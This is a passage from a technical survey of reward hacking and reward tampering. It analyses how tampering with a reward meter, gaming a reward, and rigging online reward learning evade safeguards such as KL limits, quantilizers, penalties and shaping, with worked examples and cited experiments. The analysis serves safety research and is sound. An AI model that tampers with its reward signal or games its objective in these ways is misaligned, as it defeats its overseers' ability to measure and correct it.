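On the set of never-tampering policies, observed and intended reward are unhackable at every discount factor. The meter stays intact under these policies and shows the intended reward, so the two returns are equal. This argument depends on an intact meter being accurate. The boat that circled in the lagoon never tampered, yet circling scored higher than a policy that was better by the intended reward.

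### Sets with room for small changes

Unhackability is uninteresting when the two reward functions are equivalent on the set of policies, meaning that they rank all its policies in the same order, or when at least one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only cases of unhackability in a finite process where every state is reachable, provided that the set consists of stationary policies and contains an open set. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by sufficiently small changes in the action probabilities.

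The proof uses visit counts. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is then a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

so each reward function picks out a direction in the space of visit counts along which its return rises fastest. Unless the two functions pick out the same direction, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set leaves room to take that step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing how the two returns change with the action probabilities themselves.

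Even at $\gamma = 0.9$, the workbench rewards become hackable once we allow randomised policies. An agent that works half the time and otherwise takes a step down the corridor and back earns about 2.8 in both observed and intended return. An agent that presses the switch and idles earns an observed return of 5.9 and an intended return of 0. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, even though always working still earns the highest observed return. Hackability requires only that one such pair exists in the set, and optimisation may never encounter it.

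The theorem does not apply to the set of never-tampering policies because that set contains no open set. Any positive probability of pressing the switch takes a policy out of it. Suppose the designer instead allows the agent to press the switch with a probability below 1 per cent each time it stands at the last position in the corridor. This larger set contains an open set, and the two rewards are neither trivial nor equivalent on it, so they are hackable.

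The relaxation can also change which policy is best. If turning back moves the agent one position, it can walk to the end of the corridor and go back and forth there, with a chance of pressing of just under 1 per cent on each visit. Pressing then takes about 200 steps on average. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this policy is worth 32 on the meter, compared with 80 for honest work. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it is worth 831, compared with 800, because the cap on each attempt only delays pressing and a patient agent discounts that delay less.

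The problem remains if designers consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the observed reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues show that both sets contain open sets, so the theorem applies to them too.

### Finite sets

If the set contains finitely many policies, reward functions can differ harmlessly in more cases. Skalse and colleagues state in their second theorem that for any reward function there is another, non-trivial one that is unhackable with respect to it and not equivalent to it. They originally required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not enough and adds the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line.

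A set containing only "always work" and "press the switch and idle" shows why the condition is necessary. Two reward functions that each distinguish these policies either rank them the same way, which makes the functions equivalent, or rank them in opposite ways, which makes the pair of functions hackable. The same is true of a larger set if its policies' visit counts all lie on one line, because any reward function that distinguishes them orders them along the line in one direction or the other.

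Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that *some* suitable reward function exists. The one a designer has installed may still be unsuitable, as in the table above, where the meter fails on a finite set at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low observed return and a high intended return as evidence of hackability, even if an optimiser would be very unlikely to find that policy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change in the process. The definition also doesn't measure how large the disagreement between the two rewards is, which a designer who tolerates a small risk needs to know.

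### How much a small probability of tampering can cost

Suppose observed and intended rewards both lie between 0 and 1, and the two agree on every run in which the agent doesn't tamper. Let the policy set contain every policy that tampers with probability at most $\varepsilon$ *over the whole run*. Write $\hat J$ for observed return and $\dot J$ for intended return. Let $\pi$ be the policy in the set with the highest observed return and $\pi_0$ the best never-tampering policy. Then

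$$\dot J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_0) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;=\; \dot J(\pi_0) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first inequality holds because the two returns differ only on runs with tampering, which have total probability at most $\varepsilon$, and differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ on each such run. The second holds because $\pi$ has the highest observed return in the set, which includes $\pi_0$. The final equality holds because $\pi_0$ never tampers.

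With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the designer loses at most 1 unit of intended return. In the workbench example, the loss can come close to this limit. The agent that randomizes at the start and idles after pressing has an intended return of 79.2, which is 0.8 less than always working. If it works after pressing, the loss is only 0.04.

So hackable rewards can still be tolerable, but the bound depends on three things that are easy to get wrong. The most important is that $\varepsilon$ covers the whole run. If the agent tampers with probability 1 per cent at *each step*, the same reasoning gives a limit of

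$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

with $p = 0.01$, which is about 50 units. To get back to 1 unit, the designer has to bring the probability per step down to about one in ten thousand.

The possible loss also depends on the meter's range, and would be a hundred times larger if a jammed meter could read 100. The reward for Nayebi's REWIRE action lies outside the honest range. The intended reward must also stay in its range. If tampering might lead to a disaster that the designer would score at −1000, a 1 per cent chance of it no longer means a small expected loss.

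The third is the discount factor. With the same $\varepsilon$, the loss can reach 10 units at $\gamma = 0.999$. Returns grow by the same factor, so the loss per step is still at most $\varepsilon$.

The designer still has to keep $\varepsilon$ small, for example by starting from a policy that rarely tampers.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It starts from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human behaviour, that assigns a probability to each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected observed return, keeps the highest-ranked plans that together have probability $q$ under the reference policy, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its reference probability.

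A plan that survives the selection becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and all others drop to zero. For any event $E$, therefore,

$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(E) \le \frac{P_{\text{reference}}(E)}{q}.$$

If the reference policy tampers with probability one in a million and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer tampers with probability at most one in ten thousand. At the workbench with $\gamma = 0.99$, the quantilizer reaches this limit because the plans that go straight to the switch rank highest. Tampering at this rate can lower the intended return by at most 0.01.

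The guarantee depends only on $q$ and the reference policy, not on the quality of the ranking. If the reference policy tampers once in a thousand runs, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ tampers in at most 10 per cent of runs. A designer who wants better performance will choose a smaller $q$, but at $q$ equal to one in a million, the guarantee no longer rules out tampering in every run.

The agent must also quantilize whole plans rather than separate actions. Suppose the reference policy takes each of the five steps towards the switch with probability 0.063, so that it goes there directly about once in a million attempts. At the bench, an agent that quantilizes each action separately chooses only from the best 1 per cent of the reference policy's actions. Stepping towards the switch has the highest action value and accounts for 6.3 per cent of what the reference policy does there, so the agent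 always chooses it. The same happens at each later position, and the agent walks straight to the switch.

### Limits on relative entropy

Developers of language models commonly use a different restriction when they train with reinforcement learning. They penalise or limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, between the new policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\beta$:

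$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_{\tau} \pi(\tau)\,\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\beta(\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ runs over everything that could happen in an episode. The unit is the nat. The divergence measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour would give, on average, that it came from $\pi$ rather than from $\beta$.

Suppose again that the reference policy tampers with probability one in a million. An agent could follow the reference policy *given that it tampers*. Every run it produces is then a million times as likely as before, and the divergence is $\ln 10^6$, about 13.8 nats. Smaller budgets already allow a good deal:

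| Probability of tampering | KL divergence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.08 nats |
| 10 per cent | 1.1 nats |
| 50 per cent | 6.2 nats |
| Certain | 13.8 nats |

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and tampers in at most one run in ten thousand. An agent limited only by the same divergence can tamper in about 38 per cent of runs. The KL limit restricts the average logarithm of the probability ratio, so it permits a very large increase in the probability of one event if the agent changes little else.

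A budget can look tighter than it is when it is stated in nats per step. For example, a budget of 13.8 nats over an episode of 256 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time) is about 0.05 nats per token.

A KL limit gives an absolute guarantee when the reference policy never tampers, because any policy with a finite divergence from it never tampers either. But developers rarely have the trusted policy itself to use as the reference. They have a model that imitates it, and the model gives many actions a small probability merely because its training data doesn't rule them out.

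Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how much this difference can matter. Suppose the trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator and the new policy each take it with a tiny probability. The new policy and the trusted person are then both close to the imitator, yet the new policy's divergence from the trusted person is infinite.

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will pursue nearly maximal reward. Because data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, a variant whose program is $\Delta$ bits longer keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. An agent can therefore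 wait for the event and then adopt the reward-seeking behaviour, incurring a one-off penalty proportional to $\Delta$ however long it continues.

Twenty bits corresponds to odds of about one in a million. Describing the event, the reward and a planning procedure surely takes more than that, so a tight limit on the whole lifetime could exclude this behaviour. A limit that grows with every step will eventually allow it. More training data hardly helps, because the bound depends on the data only through the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

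Another experiment used an ordinary language model, Mixtral-8x7B, as the reference policy. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive a separate program rated the student's replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token episode, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more empty replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. A language model used to compare transcripts rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

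This is reward gaming, since the agent never interfered with the scoring program, but the same mechanism also applies to tampering. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, and staying silent after that added almost none. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even this share of training conversations had a teacher who kept saying nothing. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is itself a simple pattern and doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general.

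One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps all sufficiently plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. If the true explanation is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. Earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that the requests for help become rare. Nobody yet knows how to compute a faithful approximation of this imitator, and an agent kept this close to human behaviour may also perform less well than an unrestricted one.

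### Restricting where the agent ends up

The divergence between two policies' actions can be small even when the agents reach quite different states. After the workbench agent has pressed the switch, it can follow the reference policy exactly, which adds no further KL divergence. With the reference policy from the quantilizer example, going to the switch adds 2.8 nats on each of five steps. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the discounted average is 0.014 nats per step. The tampering agent is therefore closer to the reference policy by this measure than an honest agent that always works, which averages 0.065 nats per step because the reference policy sometimes leaves the bench.

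*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. It equals the visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ multiplied by $1-\gamma$. After pressing the switch, the agent spends nearly all its time in states that the reference policy hardly ever visits, so its occupancy measure differs from the reference policy's.

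They assume that observed and intended reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let $\hat\Delta$ and $\dot\Delta$ be a policy's improvement over the reference policy in observed and intended reward per step, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$\dot\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_\beta)}\right).$$

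If the right-hand side is positive, the intended reward has improved. The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_\beta - 1$, weighted by the time the new policy spends in each state and action. The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_\beta$ instead. If the new policy spends 95 per cent of its time after the press and the reference policy spends one millionth of its time there, $\chi^2$ is about 900,000 and the KL divergence is about 13.

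The theorem applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits. This condition can be the only protection against tampering. If the reference policy never presses the switch, observed and intended reward agree wherever it goes, so $r = 1$ and the formula gives a penalty of zero. The bound then covers only policies that never tamper. If a designer measured this perfect correlation and dropped the penalty without enforcing the condition, nothing would prevent the agent from pressing the switch.

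Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated environments and on a language model. In one environment, which comes close to tampering, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The reference policy had an intended return of 5.9, and training on the observed reward without restrictions reduced the intended return to 2.4. The best restriction on actions gave 6.3, and the best restriction on occupancy gave 9.2. In a simulation of insulin dosing, restricting occupancy improved on the reference policy, but restricting actions did not, because slightly smaller doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels.

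These results use the best penalty strength of each type, judged by the intended reward, which a designer would not normally have. The two kinds of restriction are the same in ordinary chatbot training, where a response is a single action, but they differ when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation.

### Stopping before the optimum

Designers can also limit how far the training algorithm optimizes. Skalse and colleagues point out that in many experiments, observed and intended reward rise together at first, then the intended reward suddenly collapses while the observed reward keeps rising. If training stops before the collapse, the policy set is effectively the policies reached by then.

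It is hard to know when to stop training without seeing the intended reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a pessimistic rule that halts training when further progress on the observed reward might harm the intended one. The rule prevented the collapse in every experiment, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Such a rule needs a limit on how much the two rewards can differ, and a designer who hasn't thought of the switch may set that limit too low.

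### Agents that choose imperfectly

An agent may also fall short of the optimum because its reasoning is limited. At the workbench, a nearly optimal agent can tamper even when honest work is optimal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that works for 29 steps and then goes to the switch loses less than 0.1 compared with always working, because discounting shrinks the later loss. A guarantee that the agent is within 0.1 of the best return from the start therefore permits tampering from step 29 onwards.

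*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies this effect in agents that can replace their own policy at any step. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that this ability is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences of a change and judges them by its present goals, because such an agent never adopts a policy that it expects to serve those goals less well.

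For an agent whose first policy is only within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, the expected loss from step $t$ onwards can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so the agent can lose a lot at later steps and still meet its guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the loss can be as large as 2.7 at step 100 and can reach the maximum of 100 by about step 460.

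Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. If an agent optimises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to $\varepsilon$, its loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which doesn't grow with time. Tětek and colleagues find the same for errors in its beliefs about the world and for excessive impatience. Such an agent keeps choosing what looks best to it, so it has no reason to hand control to a policy that looks worse.

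These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will deteriorate this badly. They assume the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. The growth also disappears if the agent remains within $\varepsilon$ of the best return *in every situation it reaches*, a much stronger requirement than being nearly optimal at the start.

### When the agent becomes more capable

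Some restrictions exist only because the agent isn't capable enough to leave the set. If the workbench agent doesn't know about the switch, it can find only policies that leave the switch alone, and working is the best of them. Once it learns what the switch does, the set grows. A larger set can't lower the best observed return, but it can lower the intended return. In this example, at $\gamma = 0.99$, the best observed return rises and the intended return falls.

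The change can be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot for which better optimisation produced a cartwheeling movement so effective that it broke the simulator. Tests of the earlier, weaker agents would not have revealed this behaviour. Cohen and colleagues trained four 10-nat agents, one of which learned to earn much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently optimised. A developer who had trained only that agent might have concluded that the limit was safe.

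The quantilizer's bound still holds if the search improves, as long as the reference policy stays the same. If developers replace the reference policy with a more capable imitator, they have to estimate its probability of tampering again. A list of forbidden actions is less robust to improvements in the agent. A locked corridor stops an agent that can only walk from tampering, but the agent could still tamper if it learned to persuade a technician to jam the meter. If routes that the list doesn't forbid raise the probability of tampering from zero to 10 per cent, the possible loss at $\gamma = 0.99$ rises from zero to 10 units.

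Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a safe, controlled setting and validating it before deployment. This reduces the set to one policy that people have examined. This approach doesn't cover a policy that continues to learn or plan after deployment, which may find courses of action that nobody examined.

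## Invariance constraints and what each guarantees

The guarantee an invariance constraint gives about tampering depends on what the constraint holds fixed and what it allows to change. Under reward-blindness, for instance, the agent can still walk to the switch. Four other constraints have similar names but guarantee quite different things.

| What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | The reward function, when the designer adds bonuses to it |
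| The reward function that the agent learns, on average | The agent's policy |
| The agent's average belief about what the designer values | The agent's choice among the actions open to it |
| The actions that a gate permits | The agent's own reward, its further learning, and details outside a certified description |

### Adding bonuses to the reward

The bonuses from the 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell, which leave the optimal policies unchanged, are known as potential-based shaping. They depend on a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the designer adds

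$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, so the designer can guide a learner towards promising states.

These bonuses cancel over time. If the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the discounted sum of the first $n$ bonuses is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

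because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, whatever the agent did. For an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows any policy $\pi$, the new action value is therefore

$$Q^\pi_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action value in a state shifts by the same amount, so the differences between actions stay exactly as they were.

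At the workbench with $\gamma = 0.99$, going to the switch is worth 15.1 more than always working. Suppose the designer tries to keep the agent at the bench by giving the bench a potential of 20 and every other state a potential of 0. The gap stays at 15.1. Leaving the bench now reduces the agent's reward by 20, but each step of work also adds $0.99 \times 20 - 20 = -0.2$, so work earns 0.6 per step instead of 0.8. Always working is therefore worth 60, and going to the switch is worth 75.1.

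The proof assumes that the agent keeps receiving the bonuses after it presses the switch. Suppose the state after the press has a potential of −50 and all other states have a potential of 0. The step that ends in the press then reduces the agent's reward by 49.5, and each later step adds 0.5, which eventually offsets the whole reduction. But if the bonuses reach the agent through the meter, the jammed meter reads 1 and the agent never receives the later bonuses. The agent is then left with an ordinary penalty of 49.5 for pressing the switch, which makes honest work optimal. With a potential of +50, the same fault would instead give the agent a reward of 49.5 for pressing.

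Stopping after a fixed number of steps also breaks the cancellation, because the last potential, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, remains in the sum. Without discounting, the potential of 20 at the bench would mean that tampering gives the higher return only after 125 steps instead of 25. The formal definition avoids this by requiring a potential of 0 in every terminal state.

### Penalties, and who computes them

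Unlike a shaping bonus, a penalty on leaving the bench lowers the value of leaving without lowering the value of working, but the designer has to know when to apply it. At the workbench, a line in the reward program is enough, because the designer knows where the switch is. In a less familiar environment, the designer would need a tampering detector, which would be part of the reward process, and the agent could gain by disabling it. In a causal influence diagram, this adds a path from the agent's plan to its return through the detector, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the detector as well as on the meter.

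The penalty also has to be large enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, preprint, November 2026) gives a general condition for a single choice. If the values of the actions can vary independently within an interval, a fixed penalty on the forbidden actions always works if and only if it exceeds the width of that interval. At $\gamma = 0.99$, returns from a meter that reads between 0 and 1 lie between 0 and 100, so a penalty above 100 works even if the designer doesn't know how long the corridor is.

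If the values have no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough in every case. In one of Balogh's simulations, an agent can help someone for a reward of 3 or do a task of its own instead. With penalties of 1, 10 and 1000 for the resulting harm, the agent prefers its own task once the reward for that task exceeds 4, 13 and 1003, respectively.

### Which changes of reward preserve what

Shaping is one of several ways to change a reward function without changing the optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues classify these changes by what they preserve in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. This allows what they call redistribution, in which a designer raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers it for another while keeping the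 action's average reward the same.

| What stays the same | Changes of reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The action values of a given policy | Redistribution |
| The choices of an agent that takes better actions more often, by a standard formula | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| The ranking of all gambles over what might happen from the start | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, multiplication by a positive number, and any change to rewards the agent can never reach |
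| The set of optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |

The condition for the last row is that some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The function $\Psi$ is then the best achievable value under the new reward. Actions that were not optimal may fall short of it by any amount.

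Preserving the optimal policies is therefore a much weaker requirement than preserving the gaps between actions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the designer could set the reward for a step of honest work to 0.95 or to −100, and going to the switch would be the only optimal plan either way. At 0.95, the agent would lose only 0.1 by staying honest. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole ranking of policies where possible, because a learning algorithm may not find an optimal policy.

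The classification also matters when the environment changes. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, because the cancellation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Redistribution preserves an average over outcomes that does depend on those probabilities, so it may change the optimal policies when the dynamics change. Suppose designers learn reward functions from data in a training room where the switch is disconnected, so that walking on from the last position leaves the agent where it is. Because the move from there to the state "pressed" never happens, two learned functions can agree on every action value in the training room while one assigns −1000 to that move and the other +1000. If a technician then connects the switch, an agent optimizing the first function will avoid it and an agent optimizing the second will seek it out.

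Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general: for any state and action whose transition probabilities change, redistribution can set the expected reward in the new environment to any value. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, because there is nothing to redistribute if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

A similar ambiguity affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two reward functions can have the same optimal policy, so an observer can't distinguish them from that policy alone. An observer who sees an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ working steadily at the bench cannot tell whether it values the work or the meter reading. If the observer concludes that it values the reading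 and builds a more patient agent with that reward, the new agent will go to the switch.

### Learning processes that the agent can steer

In all these cases, someone other than the agent changes the reward function. But an agent that learns its reward function from people while it acts may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines two properties that limit this influence.

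A learning process assigns probabilities $P(R \mid h)$ to reward functions once the agent has completed a history $h$ of actions and observations. The average reward function after that history is

$$\bar R_h = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R.$$

The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of $\bar R_h$ is the same under every policy, from every point in the interaction onwards. Otherwise it is riggable. The process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning a fact about the environment $\mu$ that determines the reward function, perhaps only with some probability:

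$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The paper's example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who has settled on banking, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has settled on medicine. There are three cases:

- If the parents certainly agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
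- If the mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.
- If the answers are independent and each is equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Either question leads to each career with probability ½. But in a world where the parents disagree, no fact determines the right career, because it depends on whom the child asks.

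Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect its own actions to shift its belief about a fixed fact in a particular direction. The paper also proves a partial converse. For every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process, possibly with a larger set of environments, predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every history. An agent that maximises expected reward behaves the same way under both.

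That equivalence is algebraic, and the matching process may be one that no designer would choose. Let $R_B$ and $R_D$ be the banker and doctor reward functions. When the parents' answers are independent, the matching process assigns $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ to the world where both say "banker". It assigns $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ to the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers these two worlds equally likely, so its expected reward function is $R_B$, as in the original process. The child still does not care whether it asks the parent the designer had in mind.

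### The same average goal with twice the reward

Unriggability fixes the average goal but not the circumstances in which each goal arises. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* shows this with an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays. Normally, it gets a reward of 1 if its side wins and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, it can choose to get the reward if the other side wins instead.

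Suppose the opponent is equally strong and there are no draws.

| | Normal rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads | Plays White, rewarded if White wins | Plays White, rewarded if Black wins |
| Coin shows tails | Plays Black, rewarded if Black wins | Plays Black, rewarded if White wins |
| Probability of the goal "White wins" | ½ | ½ |
| Expected reward | ½ | 1 |

Each goal has probability ½ under both rules, so the average reward function is the same and the process is unriggable. Under the reversed rule, the agent has the goal "White wins" exactly when it plays Black, so it can earn reward by losing on purpose, which is easy. Its expected reward doubles, though it has learned nothing about chess and now does the opposite of what the designer wanted.

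An agent with a riggable process may even follow a policy that is certain to give less reward than another policy according to *every* reward function it might learn. The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable process never does this when it acts optimally. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to do it.

The paper's experiments set the career example in a small gridworld, where each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The money and the stethoscope are each one step from the start. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career a weight of ½. The designers treat the mother's answer as the correct one.

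| What the agent already knows | What it learns to do | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to ask, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

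In the first row, the agent asks a question it already knows the answer to, because the answer counts only if it asks. For the same reason, it avoids asking in the second row. Both processes are riggable. The process in the third row is unriggable, but the agent still earns less than half of what it could because it prefers the convenient source to the correct one.

At the workbench, if the agent's goal were whatever rule the meter applies at the end, the learning process would be riggable, because pressing the switch is certain to replace the rule. Requiring an unriggable process prevents this, but designers often want people to be able to modify the process while it runs, and the paper concludes that a process that allows this will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to settle in advance which facts determine the reward and how the agent may learn them. One way to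 make any process uninfluenceable is to base the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed some default policy, but this changes the agent's objective.

### Actions that keep beliefs about reward consistent

Another approach leaves interference possible but limits which actions the agent may take. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$, which gives the intended reward of each state. The agent takes one action $a$, reaches a state $s$, and observes one reward $r$.

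It has two sets of beliefs. $B$ is its model of the world, including its meter, and gives the probability $B(r \mid s)$ of each reading in each state. $C$ is its belief about the utility function. Since an intact meter would show $u(s)$, this belief implies probabilities for the reading too:

$$C(r \mid s) = \text{the probability under } C \text{ that } u(s) = r.$$

$B$ and $C$ should agree as long as the meter works. If the agent has jammed the meter, $B$ predicts a reading of 1, while $C$ still reflects what the designer might think of the state. An action is *consistency-preserving* if $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reading $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. The agent may choose only such actions.

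The agent values an action by the utility it expects to attribute to the resulting state after seeing the reading:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s,r)\, u(s).$$

Without the constraint, this is no improvement on maximising reward. After a reading of $r$, the agent believes only in utility functions with $u(s) = r$, so the inner sum equals $r$ and $V(a)$ is simply the expected reading. With the constraint, $B(r \mid s)$ can be replaced by $C(r \mid s)$, and averaging the agent's later beliefs over the readings gives back its original belief $C(u)$. The value becomes

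$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s),$$

in which the reading no longer appears. The agent can still learn from readings, but it can't gain by producing a favourable one. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change one's belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like looking into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

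Suppose the agent at the workbench makes a single decision, either to work or to jam the meter and idle beside it. It is sure that the designer values work at 0.8, and it gives idling a 99 per cent chance of being worth 0 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1. An unconstrained agent foresees that the jammed meter will read 1 and that it will then conclude that the designer likes idling, so it rates idling above work. The constraint forbids jamming the meter because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reading of 1 and $C$ assigns it probability 0.01, so nobody has to tell the agent that pressing the switch counts as tampering.

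The protection depends on the prior belief $C$. If the prior were certain that idling beside a jammed meter is worth 1, then $B$ and $C$ would agree, so the constraint would allow the agent to press the switch, and the agent would prefer to do so. A mismatch between $B$ and $C$ can also exclude honest actions. If the agent's model predicts that the meter sometimes reads 0.7 for good work, and no utility function in the prior assigns that work a value of 0.7, the constraint forbids the work. Everitt and Hutter therefore assume that $B$ and $C$ agree in every state where the meter is intact, and that at least one action satisfies the constraint. They leave open how to specify such a prior robustly.

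Some interference passes the consistency test even with a good prior. Suppose the designer is equally likely to value a new product at 0 or at 1, and the agent can cross two wires so that the meter shows 1 for 0 and 0 for 1. Each reading has probability ½ before and after, so crossing the wires preserves consistency, though the agent will then learn the opposite of the truth. The agent gains nothing from crossing the wires in a single decision. But the theorem covers only one action and one reward, and the chess player example shows that a reversal can benefit the agent when more decisions follow.

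### Decisions that depend only on a certified description

The remaining constraint limits what a decision may depend on. In a preprint, Balogh starts from Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that AI should have "maternal instincts" towards people, and addresses the prior question of how a network could acquire a judgement about harm and keep it while it continues learning. In the simulated world, people ask for water and the agent has two steps to serve each request. The water may be poisoned, in which case the agent can replace it. The agent can also do its own task for a separate reward.

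A learned gate limits which actions the agent may take, and the agent chooses among those using its own reward. In the constructions with guarantees, the gate receives a fixed description of the situation and the proposed action, but no names. The description covers whether someone needs help, how much time is left, whether the water is clean, and how the action relates to the person who asked. There are 27 such descriptions, which Balogh calls roles, regardless of how many people there are.

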